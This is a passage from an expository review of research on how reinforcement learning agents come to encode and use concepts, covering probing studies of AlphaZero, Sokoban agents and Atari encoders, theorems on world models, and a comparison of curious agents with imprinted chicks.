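The simplest Hex concept, the bridge, shows how a concept could pass from the search to the network. Two black pieces have two empty cells between them, and either cell would connect them, so if white takes one, black can take the other. Suppose white has just taken one, and the network gives black's correct reply a probability of 0.02. The search finds that this reply wins and the others lose, so it gives the reply a probability of 0.6. That move contributes −0.6 log 0.02, or about 2.35, to the loss. If training raises the network's probability to 0.6, the contribution falls to about 0.31.

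### Behaviour improved before probe accuracy

Lovering and colleagues tested nine concepts. Seven are useful patterns, such as the bridge, ways of reaching an edge, and ladders, in which one player forces a row of moves along an edge. The other two concern cells that a player should leave alone. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell in effect already belongs to one player.

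For each concept, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards and trained linear probes to distinguish boards containing the pattern from boards with the pattern's pieces scattered at random. They reported selectivity, using boards with shuffled cells as the control. For the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per concept in which the opponent plays into the pattern and the agent loses unless it replies correctly. For dead and captured cells, the agent passes if it never fills one while playing out the game against itself.

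The tests were run at 21 checkpoints to find when each score first rose 5% above its starting level. Behaviour generally improved first, about halfway through training, and probe accuracy followed. Both levelled off near the end. The ladder concepts were an exception, because probes could detect them early. But these probes had low selectivity, so they may have relied little on the network's representations.

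The agent also began to pass the tests with search before it could pass them using only the network's move probabilities. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search.

The search itself has no weights to train, so its results can only have improved because the network guided it better. The network must therefore have learned something useful before the probes detected the concepts. Lovering and colleagues did find that the correct move began to stand out from the others well before the agent reliably chose it, and they call whatever explains this "pre-conceptual" information.

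The network receives the board's cells as a flat list, so it has to learn which ones touch. The researchers compared the weights for different cells and found that those for neighbouring cells became similar only after behaviour had started to improve. This suggests that the network learned something other than the board's layout first, but it is still unknown what.

The two kinds of test also differ in ways that could make behaviour appear to come first. In all the winning-pattern tests, the opponent is about to complete a chain, so an agent could pass many of them by blocking the chain without recognising the pattern. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that the agent's scores varied somewhat between concepts. The behavioural scores were also noisier, because each was based on 100 boards, compared with about 500 for each probe score. A noisier score is more likely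 to cross a 5% threshold early by chance. The researchers repeated each test with three random seeds, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Why the order may differ without search

An agent without search chooses its actions from its network's activations alone. If it reliably passes a test, those activations must already contain the information that distinguishes the right action from the wrong ones. This is true even if a probe for the labelled concept fails, as one did with the Atari agent that won at Pong.

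Encoding could also come long before use. A curious robot's inverse loss may train its encoder to represent the ball's position while its policy has no reason to approach the ball. This is an inference from how such agents work, and the Hex experiments did not test it. Lovering and colleagues say only that either part of AlphaZero, the network or the search, could have come first, since learning to predict the winner might have led the network to encode a concept before the search used it.

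A study outside reinforcement learning found the opposite order to the one in Hex. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on eight tasks such as addition, multiplication and sorting. On every task, a linear probe could extract the correct answer from the network at checkpoints where the network could not yet produce it.

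In the Hex study, behaviour had an advantage over the probe because it was aided by a search that looked several moves ahead. The probe had the advantage in the transformer study because it was given labelled answers, while the network still had to learn how to turn its features into an output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) raises a related objection, that studies of language models often assume changes in probe performance directly reflect what the model is learning.

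### Where the Hex network encodes concepts

Lovering and colleagues called a concept short-term if using it was enough to win, and long-term if the player would still have to connect the pattern to the edges of the board. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the last layers of the network. By the end of training, they detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers. The results were similar in smaller networks with two and four layers.

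The researchers offer two possible explanations. To recognise that a bridge wins the game, the network has to combine information from the whole board, which may take more layers. Short-term concepts also determine the next move directly, so they would plausibly appear close to the output. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

As AlphaZero trained on Hex, simple and complex concepts developed at about the same time. Even its knowledge of which cells touch, which every other concept seems to require, improved alongside the rest. Lovering and colleagues infer that AlphaZero does not learn Hex concepts in an obvious order, but they had only 21 checkpoints and could have missed an order that unfolded between two checkpoints.

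### The dead-cell concept

The agent learned to use all seven winning patterns but did less well with dead and captured cells. In 25% of the tests at the end of training, it still made moves that could not affect the game. Probes also detected dead and captured cells less well than the other concepts.

This is because AlphaZero receives a reward of 1 for a win however long the game takes, so a wasted move in a won position doesn't reduce its reward. In one endgame that Lovering and colleagues examined, the search gave most possible moves a value above 0.98. When they continued the game from there 100 times, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49.

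A failed test may therefore mean that the agent has no reason to use a concept, so the researchers built the other tests to make the agent lose if it didn't respond correctly. When they removed the opponent's threat, pass rates fell, because the agent often took a longer route to victory. They had no such way to force a response to dead cells. The poor probe scores are at least consistent with the network encoding little that its reward and search don't require.

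### Chess concepts and opening moves

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked a much larger set of concepts in a network with 20 blocks of layers. They took some of the concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 others, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained linear probes for each block at each checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They also probed the raw input and the network with its random starting weights as baselines, which many probing studies lack.

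In a run of a million training steps, most concepts remained hard to read until about step 32,000. After that, probe accuracy rose quickly across the network's first ten or so blocks and usually levelled off in the later ones.

To relate the concepts to the network's judgement, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value output from a weighted sum of concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

A large weight wᵢ means that concept cᵢ helps to predict the network's evaluation of a position. Material (the value of the pieces each side has) and space had weights clearly different from zero by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility had such weights only after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from about step 32,000, when probes also became much better at detecting concepts. At this level of detail, the network's encoding and use of concepts emerged together.

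Piece counts are a special case because the input records where each kind of piece stands, so a linear probe can count pieces by adding up parts of the input. In that sense the encoding existed before training began, and the network had to learn only how much each piece was worth. Its implied piece values approached the usual human ones after about 128,000 steps.

The network's preferences for opening moves changed soon after it learned about material. For the first 25,000 steps, it gave all first moves roughly equal probability. By step 60,000, it gave 80% of the probability to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening, up from 20% at the start. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network first learned what pieces are worth, mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, then acquired basic opening knowledge, and then refined it over hundreds of thousands of steps.

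Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, judged games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which he thought had only a crude grasp of material. He thought the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. This agrees with the order of the weights and contrasts with the parallel development in Hex. However, the whole sequence from material to openings took only 6% of training, so everything might have appeared to develop at once in a study with widely spaced checkpoints.

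These results do not settle whether the network encodes a concept before using it. They show that the network learned about material before it learned about openings, whereas the Hex study compared the encoding and use of the same concept. McGrath and colleagues measured the network's opening preferences without search, but the network had learned those preferences by imitating the search, which might have favoured good openings earlier. All the links between concepts and behaviour are also correlations, because the researchers did not change an encoding to test its effect on behaviour.

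The chess network seems to have computed information related to Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the combination of pieces each side has, without using it much to judge positions. Probes could read the score from early layers but not from the last shared layer, and its weight in the value formula was close to zero. Material became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps, although it still mattered, so a researcher who probed only the last layers might have concluded that the network was forgetting it.

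Probes are also limited to concepts that someone has thought to label. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looked for unlabelled concepts using both AlphaZero's network and its search. The method finds directions in the network's activations that correspond to a reason for playing a sequence of moves, and the researchers taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters.

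### Plans in an agent without built-in search

The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues is a better guide to agents without tree search, because it has no separate world model or search procedure. Its network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board, and it updates this internal state three times before each move. The agent trained on task rewards for 250 million steps.

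Bush and colleagues probed for both the direction of the next box push and the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square. For box pushes, a probe given only the 32 numbers for one square of the second layer had a macro F1 of about 0.93. A probe given the raw contents of that square scored 0.25, and one given the raw contents of the surrounding 3 by 3 squares scored 0.52. The network had therefore combined information from well beyond each square. An untrained network would have been a useful further baseline.

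The decoded directions usually form routes from boxes to targets. During the first few moves, the agent appears to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it often replaces a route that would block another box. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, which gave its network 15 extra updates, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. In effect, the network has learned its own search, which a probe can follow step by step. AlphaZero's tree search runs outside its network, so a probe of the network cannot detect it.

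To find out when the plans emerged, Bush and colleagues saved the agent every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes each time. Probe scores rose mostly during this period. Probes trained on the final agent scored somewhat higher, so the encoding kept improving slightly over the remaining 200 million steps.

At the same checkpoints, Bush and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only if it first waited five steps. This number rose along with the probe scores. They interpret this as evidence that the agent reliably benefits from extra thinking time only once its plans are well enough formed.

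The correlation alone is weak evidence, since any two abilities that improve during training will correlate. The probe scores may also have risen partly because the agent's behaviour became more consistent and so easier to predict. Waiting did help the agent solve more levels at the checkpoints where it improved the decoded plan more, which is more specific evidence. But an agent might use a simple plan by following it long before it can improve one by waiting, so the experiment does not establish that encoding came first.

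The agent also formed plans when the researchers removed it from the board. Using probes, they still found routes between boxes and targets, although no action could carry them out.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

Bush and colleagues tested whether the trained agent uses these encodings by altering them. A linear probe has a vector of weights w for each label, such as "left" or "never". To make the network represent a square as having a certain label, they added that vector to the numbers g for the square:

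g ← g + w

They did this on 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and on 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size:

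| Route and vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, vectors from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, vectors from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones, especially in the last layer. The random vectors still redirected the agent on about 30% of the walking levels, though their success varied greatly between sets. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Consistent with this, leaving out the "never" vectors greatly reduced success on the walking levels but reduced it much less on the box levels.

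Another experiment used the vectors to improve the agent's play. In 200 levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. When the agent moved without waiting, it always pushed the first box onto the nearby target, which blocked the corridor and made the level impossible to solve. It solved most of the levels when it had extra steps to compute before moving.

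Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let the agent solve levels without the wait. This is more convincing evidence than diverting the agent onto a longer route, because a disturbance is less likely to improve its play. In the second layer, the stepping vector often worked, while the box vector did no better than a random one. In the third layer, the box vector was much more effective than the stepping vector. Based on this difference, the researchers suggest that the agent may detect conflicts between its own path and its plans for the boxes before the third layer.

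*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined the mechanism in more detail in a Sokoban agent of the same design. Many of the numbers the network holds for each square directly represent how strongly the agent tends to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The study also analysed the network's weights to find out how it builds its plan from these numbers.

Bush and colleagues intervened only on the fully trained agent, so they showed that it uses the plan but not when it started to. Repeating the interventions at every checkpoint could show this. If a probe could read the plan after 10 million steps but the intervention vectors had no more effect than random ones until 20 million, the agent would have encoded the plan before it could use it. The test levels would have to be easy enough for the early agent to solve, or its failures would not be evidence about the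 plan.

### The missing experiment with curious agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked labelled concepts in an agent's encoding while it trained with intrinsic rewards. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards by how well the resulting world models supported new tasks, but this comparison does not establish when any concept appeared.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) comes closer to showing when agents can use a concept. Its simulated robots learned to carry out spoken-style commands, training on 60 of 180 possible sentences. Some robots had no curiosity, some were curious about vision, touch and body position, and some were curious about everything they sensed, including a voice that gave feedback. The study tracked the success rate for each type of action over training, and some types developed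 more slowly than others. The robots without curiosity could eventually carry out unfamiliar commands about as well as the most curious ones, but took much longer to get there. The success rates show when the robots could perform each type of action, but without probes we can't tell whether they encoded the relevant concepts earlier.

A study of curious agents would also need a different test of use. The Hex tests work because AlphaZero is trained to win, so a wrong move in a forced position suggests that it cannot use the concept. A curious robot with no task isn't trained to act on the ball's position. Researchers could train a new policy to fetch the ball, but the result would depend on how quickly that policy learned. They could avoid this problem with an intervention like those in Sokoban, changing the encoded position of the ball at each checkpoint and measuring whether the robot's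 movements, or its predictions of what happens next, change accordingly.

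## Do more competent agents have better encodings?

Researchers can relate encodings to competence by following a single agent through training, but this takes many checkpoints. It takes fewer resources to train many agents, probe each encoder and check whether the agents that do better also have higher probe scores. Almost all such comparisons so far have used agents trained on task rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about curious agents.

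### A strong correlation in sliding puzzles

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on the puzzle in which eight tiles and a gap fill a 3 by 3 grid. The tiles are pieces of a photograph, and the agent sees only the scrambled picture. Each training run has a fixed pool of photographs and uses one per episode. A larger pool makes the tiles harder to recognise but doesn't change the rules, moves or reward.

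De Oliveira and colleagues trained PPO and SAC agents, some with extra losses for the encoder, and counted how many steps each needed to solve 80% of its puzzles. They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes to predict the arrangement of the tiles from their outputs. Probe accuracy correlated with the number of steps at −0.81 across agents and pool sizes, so the agents whose encodings could be probed most accurately had generally learned fastest.

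Pool size probably accounts for much of this. With more photographs, agents take longer to learn and the tiles become harder to read, so mixing small and large pools produces a correlation even if the two are unrelated among agents with the same pool. The published averages for eleven kinds of agent make it possible to look at each pool size separately:

| Photographs in the pool | Average steps to 80% success | Average probe accuracy | Correlation among the eleven |
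|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million | 99.9% | −0.45 |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 94.7% | −0.28 |
| 10 | 7.1 million | 84.2% | −0.58 |

With only eleven agents, a correlation must reach about 0.60 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. None of these does, but all three point the same way, so a weaker link may well remain. (The paper's main table gives different step counts for a few agents. Using those, the three correlations are between about −0.3 and −0.4.)

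Some agents do not fit the pattern. With five photographs, a SAC agent whose encoder was also trained as a variational autoencoder solved every puzzle with a probe accuracy of only 78%, while standard PPO solved 86% of the puzzles with a probe accuracy of 96%. With ten photographs, two agents had probe accuracies of about 90%, but one needed 0.8 million steps and the other 9.2 million.

De Oliveira and colleagues probed the encoders after training, whereas the step counts measure how quickly the agents learned during it. A high probe score could therefore be a result of successful learning. Both measures also depend on the photographs. The agents solved almost no puzzles with photographs they had never seen, even after training with a pool of 100.

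### Two probes that predict Atari scores

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) avoided the timing problem by freezing their encoders before training any policy on them. They pre-trained encoders in nine ways, all on recordings of the same weak, partly trained agent playing nine Atari games. The encoders learned mainly by predicting later encodings, usually with an inverse model as well.

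They then tested each encoder with two linear probes. The reward probe predicts whether the agent receives a reward in a given frame, and the expert-action probe predicts which action a fully trained agent took in that frame. Neither probe requires hand-labeled concepts or knowledge of where a game stores the ball's position.

Finally, a new agent learned each game on top of each frozen encoder, with 100,000 steps of practice (about two hours of human play). Zhang and colleagues scaled its score so that a random player gets 0 and a human gets 1. They summarised the runs by the median and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters.

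The encoders ranked in nearly the same order on the reward probe as in the games. The printed results give a rank correlation of 0.93 with the interquartile mean game score and 0.92 with the median. For the expert-action probe, Zhang and colleagues report correlations of only 0.39 and 0.57, which could be due to chance with so few encoders.

The difference may be partly because the expert-action scores hardly varied, ranging from 22.7 to 27.7 on a scale of 100, compared with 52.7 to 70.3 for the reward probe. The expert's frames may also show advanced situations that a beginner seldom reaches in 100,000 steps.

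Even the reward probe missed some large differences. Two encoders with the same architecture but different training targets scored 67.4 and 67.7 on it, while the new agents that used them reached 0.50 and 0.83 on the human scale. The probe also needs a task that already has a reward, so it is of little use for judging an encoder before someone has chosen what the agent should do with it.

The new agents also all used Rainbow, an extension of DQN that estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Predicting an immediate reward is a short-term version of the same problem, so it makes sense that the reward probe suited them. An agent that learns its policy in another way might rely on different features.

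### The same competence with different encodings

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, June 2026) compares DQN with PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly and estimates returns only to guide those adjustments. It tests for two kinds of invariance. An encoding is invariant to a difference between two states if it gives both the same vector.

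Their example is a grid of two by two cells with a goal in the top right corner. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, later rewards count for 0.9 as much per step, and the policy goes up whenever up and right are equally good:

| Cell | Steps to the goal | Best return | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.9 | Up |
| Top left | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | Up |

*MDP symmetry* concerns the structure of the task. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal description of an environment by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) Two states are equivalent if some relabelling g of states and actions swaps them and leaves the task unchanged:

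P(s′ | s, a) = P(g(s′) | g(s), g(a)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

Reflecting this grid across its diagonal swaps the top left cell with the bottom right one, and "up" with "right". The two cells are therefore equivalent, although the agent must move in a different direction from each.

Under *policy symmetry*, two states are equivalent if the policy takes the same action in both. The bottom left and bottom right cells are therefore equivalent, although one is twice as far from the goal.

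Halvagal and colleagues trained both algorithms on overhead images of a labyrinth with six forks on the way to the goal, modelled on the mouse maze described earlier. The two networks were identical up to their output layers, and both learned to solve the task. In the DQN agent, MDP-equivalent states had similar encodings, while states that shared a best action had much less similar ones. The PPO agent showed the opposite pattern.

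The two kinds of symmetry overlap too little to confound this result. About 30% of state pairs shared a best action, and only 5% of those were also MDP-equivalent.

Neither agent's invariance can be complete, however, because the encodings must still contain the differences that the agent needs. If the DQN agent gave the top left and bottom right cells exactly the same vector, its output layer would produce the same estimates in both, and the agent would go the wrong way in one of them. In the labyrinth, 38% of the MDP-equivalent pairs require different actions.

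DQN, unlike PPO, learns from a replay buffer, so the difference might have come from the data. Halvagal and colleagues tested this on a smaller labyrinth with Deep SARSA, which learns from fresh experience like PPO but estimates returns like DQN. Its encodings resembled DQN's, which is good evidence that the learning objective caused the difference.

Two agents can do equally well on a task and still have systematically different encodings, so one encoding can be called better than another only for a given purpose. For example, a probe for the distance to the goal would probably be more accurate on the DQN agent's encoding, and a probe for the next move would probably be more accurate on the PPO agent's.

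An agent's encoding could help it learn another task. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, gave them new output layers and moved them to another of the three games. Over the next 20 million steps, the earlier training helped DQN agents more than PPO agents. It mostly had no effect on PPO agents or made them worse. The gain was largest from Space Invaders to Breakout, which share a left-right symmetry. DQN agents did not benefit when they moved from Space Invaders to Pong, whose symmetry is top to bottom.

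The pattern fits the idea that encoding a task's symmetries helps with similar tasks. But the evidence comes from only three games, with three runs per condition, and the two algorithms differ in many other ways that could affect transfer. Halvagal and colleagues call the link a correlation. They propose training PPO with an extra loss that makes it encode MDP-equivalent states similarly, which would test whether the symmetry itself helps.

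### An intrinsic loss in decision transformers

Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (*Toward Explainable Offline RL*, 2025) looked for a link between competence and the geometry of encodings in agents with a form of intrinsic motivation. The agents were decision transformers, which train on recorded experience to predict the next action from past states, actions and returns. The recordings came from four simulated bodies called Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

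Two versions added the error of random network distillation to the training loss. One computed it from the encodings of states, the other from the transformer's output. Both agents trained on fixed recordings, so neither could explore. Training also reduced the error, whereas curiosity rewards a policy for seeking it out. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of adding the error to the loss, not the effect of exploration.

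Guiducci and colleagues measured the total variance of the encodings, their average length and their average cosine similarity to one another. For each body, they report the measure that correlated most strongly with performance. This was variance for Ant (−0.91) and HalfCheetah (+0.85), and cosine similarity for Hopper (+0.66) and Walker2d (−0.95). They conclude that intrinsic motivation shapes the encodings to suit each task.

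These correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear, because each is calculated from only three points, the averages for the ordinary agent and the two modified ones. Three unrelated points give a correlation stronger than ±0.71 half the time, and ±0.95 or stronger about a fifth of the time. Picking the best of three measures makes a strong correlation even more likely to arise by chance.

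Guiducci and colleagues repeated the measurements with a second, noisier set of recordings. Recalculating the same four correlations from their results gives +0.42 for Ant, +0.25 for HalfCheetah, +0.97 for Hopper and −0.93 for Walker2d. The sign for Ant reversed and the link for HalfCheetah nearly disappeared, but the other two correlations persisted. Similar encodings went with better performance for Hopper and worse performance for Walker2d.

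Each agent's encodings also came from its own run through the task, so some differences in geometry may reflect where the agents went. If any of these links is real, no single geometry marks a good encoding across tasks.

### Does general competence require a model of the world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that sufficiently general competence requires knowledge of the world. The term "world model" is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In the theorem, it means any estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) with bounded error, whether or not the agent has a separate network for it.

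The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

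Under these assumptions, someone who knows only the policy can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. The more sub-goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the model has to be.

In the proof, a researcher offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing the ball from the middle of the room sends it into the corner with probability 0.7. The researcher asks the robot to push the ball from the middle ten times and get it into the corner either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one option with its first action, for example by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

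If r is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a competent robot turns right. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it turns left. The switch happens at 7 out of 10, so the estimate is 0.7. A less competent robot may switch slightly too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

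Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from a policy that is optimal only for goals about the next state. To send the ball into the corner with one push, the robot must know which push is most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know the probability that the push will work.

They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from their policies were more accurate. These results held even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The amount of experience drove both results, so the experiment alone would be another ambiguous correlation, but the theorem shows that the link is more than a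 correlation.

### Agents that cannot see everything

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to agents that observe only part of the state, such as a robot with one camera, and to agents that choose actions partly at random, as many do. It requires good performance only on average over a set of tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) pursues a similar extension.

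In Nayebi's tests the agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is the share of the achievable success rate that it loses. If the event has probability p, m is the distance of p from 0.5, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an event with probability 0.9, m is 0.4 and the fraction is 0.89, so an agent with a regret of 5% on such bets chooses wrongly at most 5.6% of the time. When p is close to 0.5, a wrong bet loses little, so an agent can have low regret and still often choose wrongly.

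A simple bet shows only whether the agent puts an event's probability above or below 0.5. The agent makes the same choice when the probability is 0.6 as when it is 0.9, and Nayebi proved that in some environments no set of simple bets can recover the probabilities. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this. If the agent prefers the event to a lottery with a 0.7 chance but not to one with a 0.8 chance, it treats the event's probability as between 0.7 and 0.8.

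The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose the robot stands at a door that will open with probability 0.9 if the robot picked up a key earlier and 0.1 if it did not. If the robot's view and memory are the same in both cases, it must bet the same way on whether the door will open, and over an equal mix of the two cases it wins half the time. The best possible rate is 0.9, so its regret is at least 44%. Any agent with a lower regret on this test must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

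### Could a probe read such a model?

These theorems do not imply that a probe would find a model in the agent's activations. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the policy's responses to many goals and never look at its activations. They note that their result shows the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

In the extreme case, an agent could be a giant table that lists an action for every state and every goal up to some depth. If the entries are correct, the agent meets the theorem's conditions, and the betting procedure would recover the probability that a push sends the ball into the corner. But the agent looks up only one entry each time it acts, so its encoding of the current state need not contain that probability in any form. The information is spread across many entries, while a probe reads the encoding of one situation at a time.

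A linear probe may be unable to read even information that the agent must hold in memory. Nayebi proved that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and no superfluous distinctions in memory, their memories match "up to invertible recoding". Each memory can be translated into the other without loss, but the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

Suppose two agents must remember whether they have a key (k) and whether the door is locked (d), each written as 0 or 1. One agent stores k and d. The other stores d and a number that is 1 if exactly one of the two facts is true, and 0 otherwise. The second agent's memory still determines k. But while a linear probe can recover k perfectly from the first agent, it gets at most three of the four cases right from the second, because no straight line separates the cases with a key from those without. Both agents could be equally competent,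 as long as the rest of their networks can decode what they stored.

The theorems also guarantee only the knowledge that the tests require. An agent that is never tested on doors need not distinguish locked from unlocked ones. The agent described earlier balanced a pole with high returns although its world model predicted poorly ten steps ahead. This does not contradict the theorems, because balancing a pole is a single task and Richens and colleagues assume a wide range of goals. Neither theorem applies to a curious robot that has never received a goal, however much it has learned.

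An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so its behaviour reveals little about the model. Richens and colleagues note that probing may succeed where their procedure fails in such cases.

### Three explanations for a correlation

When competent agents do have more readable encodings, there are at least three possible reasons. The encoding may cause the competence, because a policy learns more easily from features that show where the ball is. Competence may improve the encoding, because an agent that can reach and push the ball collects more varied images of it. Or a third factor, such as the size of the photograph pool, the length of training or the size of the network, may affect both. More than one of these can be true at once, but experiments can separate them:

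| Experiment | Encoding causes competence | Competence brings better data | A third factor drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train new policies on different frozen encoders | Success differs | No difference | No difference |
| Train identical encoders on recordings from weak and strong policies | No prediction | Probe scores differ | No difference |
| Hold the suspected third factor constant | Correlation remains | Correlation remains | Correlation disappears |

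Experiments that swap frozen encoders have given the clearest results. In Zhang and colleagues' Atari experiment, the new agents differed only in their encoders, and their scores differed widely. Because the encoders were already frozen, the agents' competence could not have improved them.

McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, did something similar with a simulated robot arm that had to grasp an object. They trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 images from random movements, then trained policies on its encodings. When the object was always in the same place, these policies succeeded almost every time after 10,000 episodes, while policies that learned from pixels succeeded about 20% of the time. When the object's position varied, the policies trained on encodings succeeded nearly 40% of the time, and the pixel-trained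 policies learned almost nothing.

The images came from earlier random movements and did not depend on what the policies later did, so competence could not have produced the better encodings. However, the two groups of policies had different architectures, which may have contributed to the gap. McInroe and colleagues also claim that an agent needs a well-organised internal representation to choose good actions, but they base this on plots of hidden layers, which cannot show causation.

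In a similar experiment on the puzzle benchmark, De Oliveira and colleagues copied the encoder of a trained PPO agent into an otherwise untrained agent. With five photographs, the new agent reached 80% success after 5.6 million steps, compared with 7.8 million for an agent trained from scratch. After training, the new agent's probe accuracy was 96.8%, almost the same as the other agent's 96.4%. Because the encoder kept training, the experiment shows its value as a starting point, which a probe applied only at the end could not detect.

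The idea that more competent agents generally collect better data has less support. In the tree-shaped maze, the agents that most readily pursued the reward learned the worst world models because they visited fewer places. In the scanned houses, the curious policy collected useful images even though its own encoder was poor at recognising scenes. Being good at one task can either narrow or widen an agent's experience, so this explanation may predict a negative correlation between competence and encoding quality in some environments and a positive one in others.

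A difference between frozen encoders still does not show that the probed concept is responsible, because they differ in many features at once. Zhang and colleagues' reward probe may have picked out encoders that were richer in general. To test one concept, an experimenter could take a single frozen encoder, find the direction a linear probe uses to read the ball's position, and remove that direction from every encoding before training a new policy. As a control, another policy would train on encodings with a random direction removed.

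Suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time with the full encoding, 78% with a random direction removed, and 45% with the ball's direction removed. Most of the drop to 45% then comes from losing the readable position of the ball. If success instead stays near 80% without the ball's direction, the policy may not need the ball's position, or it may recover it nonlinearly from other features. Training a more flexible probe on the altered encodings could distinguish between these two explanations.

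## How do curious agents compare with animals?

Comparing agents shows which learned more, but not how much they could have learned from the same surroundings. Animals provide a separate standard. Infants inspired the playroom experiment described earlier, but researchers can't raise an infant in a bare room with a single object. Chicks walk on their first day and need no parent, so researchers can control everything they see from the moment they hatch.

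### Raising chicks and agents with one object

In experiments published in 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a computer-drawn shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks normally imprint on something they see soon after hatching, becoming attached to it and staying close, so Wood could test what a chick recognised by measuring how long it spent beside each screen.

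The tests took place in the second week. In the imprinting trials, one screen showed the chick's object and the other was blank. In the recognition trials, the second screen showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The chick's object appeared in one of 12 ranges of views, 11 of them new to the chick. The unfamiliar object always appeared in the range from which the chick had originally seen its own object. In most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had originally seen than the chick's own object was.

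*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) built a copy of this chamber in a video game engine and raised 312 agents in it. The agents saw through a simulated camera and could turn or move forwards and backwards. A third learned from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and a third from random network distillation. The rest used Contrastive Curiosity, which rewards views whose encodings are far from those of earlier views. After a million steps with no other reward, the researchers froze the agents' weights and scored them as Wood had scored the chicks.

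All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. When shown their object and a blank screen, the chicks spent an average of 88% of the time beside the object. The agents averaged 67% with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, 59% with random network distillation and 50%, no better than chance, with Contrastive Curiosity. In the recognition trials, 87% of the chicks preferred their own object across the new views, compared with 5% of the agents.

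Even the 5% pass rate may overstate what the agents learned. The chicks passed if their preference was significant at the 5% level. If the same rule applied to the 312 agents, about 8 would have passed by luck in a two-sided test, or about 16 in a one-sided test, and about 16 did pass. Luck cannot explain the 21% that significantly preferred the unfamiliar object. These agents seem to have learned to approach a particular view, whichever object produced it.

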